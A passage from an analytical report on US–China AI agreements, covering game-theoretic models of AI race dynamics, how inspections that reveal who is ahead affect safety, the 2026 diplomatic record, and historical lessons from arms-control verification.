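Katzke and Futerman expect an agreement limited to ASI to expose few secrets, because an ASI project would be separate from civilian AI and from the armed forces. States could, for example, avoid training frontier models at sites where they run military AI. Keeping ASI separate would be harder under Daley's declaration rule, because companies train their commercial models on the largest clusters, and the size of a training run does not show whether its developer is aiming at superintelligence or a better product.

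The two states in this trust dilemma are identical, so the model cannot show whether the leader and the follower would both join. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give one of them a lead. Each state either races or pauses to maximise safety, and one of them eventually builds ASI. The payoffs are:

- 1 for winning safely
- 1 − W for losing safely, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 (none) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
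- −C for each side if the winner loses control of its ASI

The winner has a 15% chance of losing control if it raced and no chance if it paused. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% figure on surveys of AI researchers.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the size of the lead and σ measures how much luck can offset it. A state that races while its rival pauses improves its position by 0.15. With Δ and σ both at 0.1, the follower wins 27% of the time if both pause and 62% of the time if it alone races. Racing alone raises the leader's chance only from 73% to 92%. The follower gains more from racing alone, so it must fear catastrophe more than the leader does before it will pause.

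Each state keeps to a mutual pause if:

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (the rival's chance of winning if both pause) − 1

The table applies this formula to several cases.

| Lead Δ | Luck σ | Winner's advantage W | Leader keeps to the pause if C is at least | Follower keeps to the pause if C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.39 | 2.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.19 |
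| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 3.93 |

Whether a moratorium holds depends on C, which is how bad each state thinks losing control would be relative to how good a safe victory would be. With a lead of 0.1 and a winner that takes everything, a moratorium holds only if C is at least 2.79 for both states. Between 2.79 and 4.31, a mutual race is also stable, so each state still needs to trust that the other will pause. Above 4.31, the leader would pause whatever the follower did, and the follower would then pause too. With a lead of 0.3, the leader pauses at any value of C, but the follower races unless C reaches 3.93. Roussel and colleagues use the term "subversion" for the outcome in which the leader pauses and the follower races.

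In their model, the follower is reluctant to join because a pause leaves the lead intact. Both states continue with full precautions and the leader will probably still win, so the follower gives up its best chance of overtaking. In the constructed example, the leader is reluctant because the agreement itself reduces its lead. Daley's rule lets both countries keep training and would by itself leave most of the lead in place, but inspections that leaked methods would erode it. Whether a designer has to persuade the leader or the follower may therefore depend on how well the agreement protects secrets.

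Roussel and colleagues model a game that is played only once, and they set aside the problem of verifying a pause. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible, but their formula always produces a winner, so σ measures uncertainty about who wins. They also assume that the states know how large the lead is. They conjecture that a moratorium would be stable under more conditions if the states did not know this, which would make it risky for inspections to reveal each state's rank, but they have not modelled that case.

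They do argue that governments are coming to see C as higher, citing open letters from researchers, American opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments set up from 2023 on. This shows growing concern, but a concerned government can still think that C is below 2.79.

### Why a leader may still refuse

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and rejects it. AGI here means AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every cognitive domain. Supporters of racing assume that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it can dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who controls it, and that others are already racing or soon will be.

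Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this view as a prisoner's dilemma, and Harack and colleagues also compare the situation to one. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Unlike in the trust dilemma, each state would cheat if it could do so safely, so the agreement needs stronger monitoring. A verified agreement would still help both states, since both prefer that neither races over both racing.

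A leader that expects a lasting advantage may not even share that preference. If it would rather have both states race than both hold back, game theorists call the situation deadlock. Better monitoring cannot resolve a deadlock, because the leader would stay out even if it were certain that the follower would comply. The leader in the constructed example is in this position whenever p is below 1/7. If it expected 9 of the 10 units from a safe race, it would stay out of the original agreement until p reached 1/3.

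Katzke and Futerman's argument applies here too, because a more valuable victory may also be more dangerous. Rivals have much more reason to attack a project that would put them at the leader's mercy than one that promises modest gains. A leader that raises its estimate of the prize from 7 to 9 should therefore also raise its estimate of p. If p rose from 0.2 to 0.35, the leader would join after all.

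This reply is weaker if the prize is economic. A leader might expect better AI to bring years of higher growth and exports but no prospect of conquest. Its rivals would then have less reason to risk a war, but the leader would also have less to gain from staying ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that losing the race is much less frightening if the winner cannot dominate the loser, who may catch up.

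### How a leader could reassure its rival

An agreement that keeps the leader ahead leaves the follower worrying about how the leader will use its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) models how the United States could reassure a rival before obtaining AI powerful enough to threaten that rival's survival. In the model, the US government is either restrained or aggressive, and the rival cannot tell which. The government first sends a costly signal. The rival then either starts a preventive conflict, which reduces each side's payoff by c, or waits. If the rival waits, the United States gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Exploiting it is worth V to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one.

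Suppose c is 2 and V is 6, and the United States makes a visible sacrifice that it can never recover. A restrained government would give up as much as 2 to avoid the conflict, while an aggressive one would give up as much as 8 because it also expects to gain 6 later. The aggressive government can therefore copy any sacrifice that a restrained one is willing to make, so the rival can't tell from the sacrifice which kind of government it faces.

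A penalty that the United States incurs only if it breaks its word works better. If the penalty is at least 6, even an aggressive government gains nothing by exploiting its advantage, and the rival can wait without knowing which kind of government it faces. Public promises create such a penalty because breaking them damages a government's reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that the damage would be large enough. American voters may not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, and other countries may have little leverage over a state that has become dominant.

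They therefore consider escrow, in which a third party holds assets that the United States would forfeit if it broke its promise. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. But a dominant United States might take the chips back by force, or might gain so much from dominance that it could accept losing them.

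A restrained government can also become aggressive, or lose office to one that is. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival waits only if it thinks the chance of either is at most c divided by the loss it would suffer if the United States exploited its advantage. If c is 2 and that loss is 10, the limit is 20%.

The model assumes the decisive advantage is certain to arrive. Patell and Guest expect reassurance to be easier in reality, because the rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible or may expect to catch up. The promise then has to last only until the balance changes. Under Daley's rule, the leader would declare what it was about to train but not how it intended to use the AI model, so a follower might want assurances about that use as well as inspections.

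### What could bring a reluctant side in

In the constructed example, the follower has to compensate the leader. China could do this in several ways outside AI, including through access to its market and its rare-earth minerals. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, China agreed in September 2026 to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and the two governments continued to work on US concerns about rare-earth supplies. Neither government linked these measures to AI, but they show that such compensation is possible.

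Coal producers would receive the payment while AI laboratories lost their secrets. The laboratories would therefore still have reason to oppose the agreement unless the US government passed some of the gain on to them. A leader that receives the full payment on signing has no further reason to stay, so the follower should pay in instalments that stop if the leader withdraws.

If the follower is reluctant to join, the leader can pay it to do so. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gives developing countries more time to comply and helps them pay for it through a fund. Its members can calculate the cost of replacing a refrigerant, but nobody can put a comparable price on a lost chance to lead in AI.

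A leader could promise to share benefits such as medicines, scientific results or access to its models. In Roussel and colleagues' model, this lowers W because losing the race becomes less bad. Reducing W from 1 to 0.7 in the table lowers the follower's threshold from 2.79 to 1.65. But the follower has to believe the promise, and a leader that could take everything might not keep it. Benefits that begin when the agreement does are more convincing than a share of a future victory. They may also strengthen the follower, which is a serious problem for the leader if the follower could later use that strength against it, as in Powell's model.

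The same problem is more serious if the leader offers chips, which would make the agreement more attractive to China but also add to what China could use for an undeclared run. Giving China access to chips in a data centre abroad would be safer for the leader, which could cut off that access after a breach.

The offer may also be losing its value. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get under US export licences, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had ordered few. According to TechRadar, he attributed this to China's efforts to build its own supply, though he thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right about the gap, China might still want chips better than the H200, but the US would be more reluctant to sell them.

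The agreement could set unequal limits, letting the leader train larger models than the follower or giving the follower's inspectors less access. In the constructed example, a rule that moved 1 unit back to the leader would return the values to 6 and 4 and lower the required p from 2/7 to 1/7. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 similarly allowed Britain and the United States five tons of battleships each for every three it allowed Japan. Japan accepted the ratio but gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. A ratio that reflects the balance of power at signing can become unacceptable to a follower as it catches up.

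Equal limits are not necessarily fairer, because the same duty can burden one side more than the other. In Harack and colleagues' Oxford report, this happens to a state that is bluffing and a regime that fears attack. Giving each side different inspection rights could offset this, but negotiators would have to justify the difference to domestic critics who see only that the other country got better terms.

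### The US–China record in 2026

US and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had earlier announced plans for an incident line. CBS News reported that on 26 September both governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents, with a dialogue on AI to follow in November.

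Other claims about the summit came only from the American side. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term that Trump prefers. Trump told reporters why he did not want to share more: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He said that the American lead was at least a year or a year and a half, and that some people thought it was two years, but he gave no measure for the lead. A leader in deadlock would reason this way, but a leader that wanted better terms would also have reason to say the same thing.

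In November, Bessent said that Washington expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Pre-release testing is closer to verification than anything else on the public agenda, but exchanging methods would give neither side access to the other's models. As of 17 November, the talks were still due. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was not public who would staff the incident channel or how the two sides would respond to an alert.

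Washington tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November, announcing measures to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Such restrictions can make an agreement harder to reach. If they changed the value of a safe race in the constructed example from 7 for the leader and 3 for the follower to 8 and 2, the follower would have more reason to join, but the leader would require a p of 1/4 instead of 1/7. Washington could also offer to lift the restrictions in return for inspections, but neither government has publicly proposed this.

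Bessent announced the understanding about humans in military AI decisions after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account was more general. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out that China's foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems. Both governments have endorsed human control in general terms, but the evidence for the military commitment is Bessent's account.

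Trump's and Xi's broader positions fit their countries' places in the AI race. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology, while Xi had said in July that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi also called for more open-source AI and offered to help developing countries build their capabilities. Wider sharing benefits a follower because it reduces the winner's advantage. But Xi has not said publicly that he would admit foreign inspectors to Chinese data centres, so Washington may not be the only obstacle to an agreement.

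The incident channel requires much less of either side than inspections would. The Straits Times reported in November that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore it, which is a weaker commitment than September's promise to set it up. If each government can choose what to report, the leader gives up little of its advantage and the follower does not have to open its sites. Both could therefore accept the channel even if they would reject Daley's declaration rule.

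## What changes when inspections reveal who is ahead

Inspections under Daley's rule would show each government how large the other's training runs are, and so roughly which country is ahead. Knowing this can change how both behave, even if neither cheats. A state that learns it has a comfortable lead has time to test its models more carefully, while one that learns its rival is close behind may skip tests to stay in front, and the rule allows both.

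### A race in which the higher score always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

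A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is no better for it than a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and both know that the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as:

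(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

Armstrong and colleagues report that the leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if its lead, Δ, is at least as large as e. With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.05 allows a safety level of only 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster to 90%.

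Armstrong and colleagues compare this case of public information with two others. With private information, each team knows only its own capability c and chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), so weak teams take the largest risks. With no information, teams don't even know their own capability, and both choose μ/(2e), or 1 if 1 is lower. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

| Enmity e | Range of capability μ | Disaster risk, no information | Disaster risk, private information | Disaster risk, public information |
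|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that danger grows as teams learn more about each other. The first row is an exception, and they acknowledge that public information can be safer than private when both μ and enmity are low. At e = 0.5, public information becomes more dangerous than private once μ exceeds about 1.67. The race is most dangerous under private information when both teams happen to be weak, and under public information when they happen to be close in capability. As the range of capability widens, the first situation becomes rare faster than the second.

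In every row, the safest case is the one in which neither side has any information, but no agreement can bring that about, because laboratories know things about their own models. Inspections would move the two countries from roughly private information towards public information, so a designer needs to compare the private and public columns.

### When luck also affects who wins

In reality a team with a slightly lower score sometimes wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the structure of the earlier model but make winning a matter of probability:

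chance of winning = 1/(1 + exp(−m × (own score − rival's score)))

The factor m, or decisiveness, sets how much a higher score improves a side's chance of winning the race. At m = 0, both sides are equally likely to win. As m grows, the higher-scoring side's chance of winning approaches certainty. Armstrong and colleagues assume from the start that the higher-scoring side always wins.

The effect is easiest to see in an exact tie, where each state has a 50% chance of winning. If one state cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by εm/4, and winning rather than losing is worth e × s to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if it wins, which costs it ε/2. The gain equals the cost when:

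s = 2/(m × e)

A race with low decisiveness is therefore not necessarily dangerous, even when the rivals are tied. The table gives the leader's safety, calculated from Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula for winning, when e = 0.5 and both states know the size of the lead.

| Decisiveness m | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.05 | Exact tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
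| 40 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Higher score always wins | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |

At m = 10, a state that learns its lead is 0.05 rather than 0.2 reduces its safety from 0.53 to 0.42. If the higher score always wins, the state reduces its safety from 0.40 to 0.10 when it learns this.

This is why the two papers reach different conclusions about disclosure. In a simulation with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. Even above 6, the harm from disclosure need not be large. With the same μ and enmity, the 2013 formulas for a race in which the higher score always wins give a risk of about 49.5% whether information is public or private.

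In these versions of the model, only the winner's precautions affect the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser tests dangerous systems too, as both countries' laboratories do in the US–China case. They find that this raises the risk regardless of what the states know about each other, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high once the remaining steps are clear. They point out that American, Soviet and German scientists published major results on nuclear fission before a bomb looked achievable, and that secrecy came later. If they are right, an agreement that discloses rank could make the race safer in its early years and more dangerous towards the end. A government convinced,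 rightly or wrongly, that more compute reliably produces a better model will behave as if m were high.

Two Cold War cases illustrate how revealing who is ahead can either slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States built up quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible information about the Soviet programme might have prevented this race. In the other case, the launch of Sputnik revealed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States sped up its satellite programme. These cases do not test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it and they differed in many other ways.

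### A wide lead, a narrow lead and a lead that one side can see

In a constructed example, the leader's capability is 0.45, enmity is 0.5 and the higher score always wins. Before any inspection, each state knows only its own capability, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.30. The table shows which state wins, and at what safety level, after inspections show one or both states who is ahead. The rows where only one state knows who is ahead are based on the assumption that the other does not suspect what its rival knows.

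| Who learns the size of the lead | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Leader wins, 0.30 | Leader wins, 0.30 |
| Both | Leader wins, 0.40 | Leader wins, 0.10 |
| Leader only | Leader wins, 0.37 | Leader wins, 0.32 |
| Follower only | Leader wins, 0.30 | Follower wins, 0.25 |

Mutual disclosure makes this race safer if the lead exceeds 0.15, a third of the leader's capability, and more dangerous if the lead is smaller. In general, disclosure helps if the lead exceeds e/(1 + e) of the leader's capability, where e measures the rivals' hostility, so the lead must be wider when rivals are more hostile.

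If inspections confirm that the United States has a wide lead, American laboratories can spend more time on testing, and China has little to gain from racing to catch up because it would probably fail. The United States is then more likely than China to leave the agreement, since warning of a rival's progress is worth less when the rival is far behind. China still wants warning of what the United States is about to train, but it may resent inspections that exposed its weakness.

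Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in a dynamic model by Stafford and others, a wider gap reduces risk between moderate rivals but increases it between very hostile ones. One way to discourage a distant follower from taking dangerous risks is to compensate it. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When leadership is very valuable, whether such a pact holds depends on the size of the gap, so the parties would need some information about rank to design it.

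If inspections showed that the American lead was a few weeks rather than the year or more that Trump has claimed, both countries would have reason to speed up. Roussel and colleagues also find that the pressure to race is strongest when competitors are nearly level. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a follower cuts corners to gamble for the lead if it is both close behind and very hostile, but a less capable or less hostile follower holds back. Either country might leave the agreement if it thought a short sprint without inspectors would decide the race.

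The leader would also want closer monitoring when it had the most to hide. If inspections showed that the follower in Gan's model had as much compute as the leader, the time the follower needed to catch up with a halted leader would fall from 12 months to 4.4, and deterring a secret advance would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Even with equal inspection rights, only one country may know who is ahead if it already had better intelligence about the other. If only the leader knows, it can relax a little, because it no longer has to guard against a stronger rival than the one it faces. If only the follower knows, it can tell whether a sprint would succeed. In the example, it overtakes the leader when the lead is 0.05 and does nothing when the lead is 0.2.

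A leader that lost its position this way would have good reason to expel the inspectors. More likely, it would suspect the danger beforehand and either cut back on safety as a precaution or refuse access. The follower would then lose its informational advantage, but the race would be no safer.

### Reporting less, later or at the same time

Both governments would have to choose a form of reporting before they knew what it would reveal, because selective disclosure would not work for long. If the secretariat disclosed the lead when it was wide and concealed it when it was narrow, both governments would soon learn to infer a narrow lead whenever it disclosed nothing.

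The secretariat could report only whether a run passed the threshold. This would conceal how far above the threshold each country was training, but would still reveal something about rank. Suppose two countries' capabilities are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the expected gap between them is 1/3. If reports show both above a threshold of 0.5, the expected gap falls to 1/6, and if they show only one above it, the expected gap rises to 1/2. A yes-or-no report can therefore show that the race is close.

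This kind of reporting gives considerably less assurance, because a run just above the threshold and one a hundred times larger would produce the same report, and the larger run is the one a rival most needs to know about. It suits a cap on training, where the only question is whether a country exceeded the limit, better than it suits Daley's rule, which is meant to give warning.

**Delayed reports** would make information about who is ahead out of date. If China were six months behind, a report on an American training run that arrived six months late would describe a level China had roughly reached by then. But a 100-day run would be over before the report arrived.

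*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how delays in seeing a rival's progress affect mutual restraint. Each of two firms earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. Each firm can race or keep pace with safety research, and sees its rival's progress only after a delay. A firm that secretly races builds a lead during the delay, and by the time its rival starts racing in response, that lead is permanent.

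In the model, the danger from racing determines how long reports can lag before restraint fails. If the danger is low, firms race even when reports are almost immediate. If it is high enough, restraint can survive any lag. At levels in between, restraint survives only up to a maximum lag, which can change quickly.

Suppose racing adds one unit of capability per unit of time and safety research advances half as fast. A firm's profit rises at a rate of 2 with its own capability and falls at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and the firm discounts the future at a rate of 3. If disasters arrive at a constant rate of 0.6 whenever capability is ahead of safety research, the maximum reporting lag is about 0.09 units of time. At a rate of 0.9, it is about 0.61, nearly seven times as long. These units do not convert into months, but the comparison suggests that governments that fear the technology can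 tolerate slower reports than those that do not.

Fudenberg and Koh recommend revealing developers' progress on unreleased AI models. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access inside a developer, could do this with little delay. Their analysis models competition between firms, but they think it may also apply to the United States and China.

Shorter reporting delays do not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider firms that stop development for good and learn only after a random delay that a rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, both may race forever, because a firm that stopped would fall further behind before its rival noticed. A shorter delay makes stopping safer, but it also means a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. When each firm has moderate trust that its rival is rational, slightly faster reporting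 can therefore end an arrangement in which both would have stopped early, while a further improvement restores it.

**Aggregated reports** would give national totals instead of individual runs. A total of 10^26 operations in a quarter could mean ten runs of 10^25 or one run of 10^26, which imply very different positions in the race. The secretariat could still compare the total with what a country's chips could have performed. But a rival would not learn which laboratory had started an unusually large run, and might not learn of the run until the quarter ended.

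Reporting only national totals would make it harder to rank individual laboratories. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk of disaster is 42% with two teams and 67% with five, because the leader is likely to have a closer rival when there are more teams. Reporting totals would help less if laboratories in the same country already knew a good deal about one another.

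**Simultaneous disclosure** would release both countries' reports at the same time, so neither could use the other's figures before submitting its own. The reports need not omit any detail, so this option reduces assurance less than the others. However, neither report would be released until both countries had filed, so a country could delay warning about its own runs by filing late. The secretariat could set a deadline and treat a missed one as grounds for a visit.

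This remedy addresses one-sided knowledge but not a narrow lead that both countries discover together. In the constructed example, it would change the winner from the follower, with a safety level of 0.25, to the leader, with a safety level of 0.10. The leader might prefer that outcome, but the risk of disaster would be higher.

A reasonable compromise for Daley's rule would be to report the start of a large run promptly and to both sides at once, give its size in broad bands, and release further detail later. A rival would get the warning it joined the agreement to receive but would find it harder to measure a narrow lead. The bands would have to be narrow enough to distinguish an ordinary run from an exceptional one, so they would still reveal some information about who is ahead.

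### Evidence from simulation games

All of these results come from models, in which the modeller decides how much capability matters, how hostile the rivals are and how they respond. Simulation games at least let people make the choices. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, held between 2020 and 2024 and lasting almost 200 hours in total. Players in the game represent the US and Chinese governments and AI companies.

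In the games, the companies usually raced each other, and they tended to stress safety to governments while giving it a lower priority internally. Teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, and the losing side often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its system. Good outcomes almost always required coordination, but players commonly deceived each other even after agreeing to slow down. These games were closer to the dangerous narrow race in the models than to the comfortable wide lead.

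The findings come from a structured interview with the game's three senior facilitators about what they had seen. They include no comparison between sessions where players knew their rank and sessions where players didn't, so they cannot show whether disclosure caused any of this behaviour. The game's rules may also have encouraged it.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that players spied on one another constantly, and that theft of trained models or technical secrets was among the most common events. If real governments do the same, disclosure would have a smaller effect than it does in the models, where private information becomes public, and the country with the weaker spies would learn the most from it.

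## Choosing what to inspect

Two agreements with the same purpose can require very different inspections. An agreement to stop a state from building nuclear weapons could ban either producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that fuels a bomb, or turning that material into weapons. Coe and Vaynman note that inspectors could check a production ban at a few large plants, which work slowly and are hard to disguise. Weapons work is quick, small in scale, and similar to tests of conventional explosives, so checking a ban on it could mean opening many military bases to inspectors.

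An AI agreement offers a similar choice. To check Daley's declaration rule, inspectors could examine chips, data centres, runs, finished models or researchers' work.

### A procedure for choosing

A designer can ask three questions about each possible object of inspection:

1. How much can the other side see without cooperation? If satellites, spies and public records would reveal any violation that matters, the agreement needs no inspectors.
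2. How easily can an observer tell permitted uses from forbidden ones? The harder this is, the closer inspectors must get.
3. How many secrets lie beside the object? The more there are, the more the inspected side loses by letting inspectors get close.

The questions about telling uses apart and about nearby secrets come from *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), a study of technologies with both military and civilian uses. It defines distinguishability as how easily an observer can tell the two uses apart. This depends on whether military and civilian versions differ in appearance, manufacture or deployment, and on how quickly a civilian item can become a weapon.

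Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. Inspecting a highly integrated technology exposes more information, because what inspectors learn about one item may apply to many others and other sensitive equipment is likely to be nearby.

If an object needs close inspection and has important secrets beside it, the designer can look for another object that shows whether a party is following the same rule, narrow the rule to what the parties can safely check, or move the secrets elsewhere. If none of these is possible, the parties probably won't agree.

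Vaynman and Volpe applied their two measures to 24 technologies. Some changed category over time, which gave 29 cases.

| | Few other uses nearby | Many other uses nearby |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. States reached agreements with few obstacles. | 16 cases, including warships. States relied on their own intelligence or tightly restricted inspections. |
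| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear fuel production. States sometimes accepted intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons. States reached almost no agreements. |

Nuclear fuel shows why it matters what other secrets inspectors could learn. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. States accepted this under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because a civilian nuclear plant reveals little else about a country's military. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that their country was not building a bomb.

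Vaynman and Volpe did the classification themselves and left out components such as microprocessors. Their placement of AI in the bottom right cell is therefore a forecast about AI in general, not a finding about chips or training runs.

### Objects that states could watch from outside

The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and its armour and guns set it apart from merchant ships. Britain's Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long. Spies might miss a small excess over a ship's permitted tonnage, but not a large one. No state had to fear what inspectors might learn, because there were none. The treaties held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s.

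Long-range missiles were harder to verify at first. When the United States proposed a freeze on them in 1964, its satellites had already found the main Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet space programme used the same rockets and launch facilities as the missile force. The United States therefore asked to inspect both. The Soviet Union had warned at the UN in 1959 that inspections would reveal information harmful to security. It refused the request, and the talks failed.

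In the SALT I talks, which produced limits on missiles in 1972, the United States no longer asked for inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to changes in the rockets, because the Soviet Union had moved its missiles into hardened silos while its space launchers grew larger and stayed at well-known sites. An American intelligence estimate from 1971 supports Vaynman and Volpe, since it used these physical differences to tell the missile and space programmes apart. Both explanations may be right, because monitoring depended on the silos as well as on satellites good enough to see them. This suggests that AI developers could make monitoring easier by building differently, for example by keeping large training clusters apart from other computers.

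### Secrets beside the object

The powers that limited warships also discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Conscription could expand an army quickly, and a factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspections could have helped, since Britain and France both thought Allied supervision of German disarmament after the First World War had worked. France wanted inspections to be sure Germany stayed weak.

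Britain feared inspections because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had guaranteed France against German attack, and inspections would have shown the French how little that guarantee was worth. The United States feared that Japan would learn about American defences in the Philippines. Competition on land and in the air continued.

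Vaynman and Volpe class aircraft as easy to distinguish, which seems to contradict this account. Both can be right if a finished bomber is distinctive but the factory that could build one is not. The three questions therefore work best when a designer asks them about the exact thing inspectors would look at, rather than about a whole technology.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the evidence inspectors needed in Iraq was in the same places as the regime's most dangerous secrets. American intelligence had missed the extent of Iraq's earlier nuclear programme, so only intrusive inspections would have reassured Washington. But the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, also protected Saddam Hussein. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, and inspectors who searched them would have learned how he was guarded.

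Saddam had reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed visits, mainly at sites connected with his security. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that the war would not have happened without this conflict between transparency and security. Their claim is hard to test, because the United States was trying to remove Saddam anyway.

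Anti-satellite weapons caused similar difficulties for the superpowers. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. By the 1980s, satellites served both armies and businesses, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspecting satellites could disclose too much about American military and civilian systems. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

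The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but provides for no routine inspections. Peaceful laboratories use many of the same microbes and much of the same equipment, and biotechnology is now part of many industries. The convention's members began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would endanger its biodefence work and its companies' trade secrets without reliably catching cheats. The negotiations collapsed, and there is still no protocol. Vaynman and Volpe count the convention's weak verification as support for their theory.

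### Changing the object or narrowing the rule

Negotiators have sometimes avoided this problem by changing what the agreement covers. The 1963 test-ban talks stalled when Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Khrushchev feared that inspectors would spy, and the United States feared that it could not tell a small underground test from an earthquake using distant instruments. They settled on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without inspectors, but both countries continued testing underground, which the treaty did not ban.

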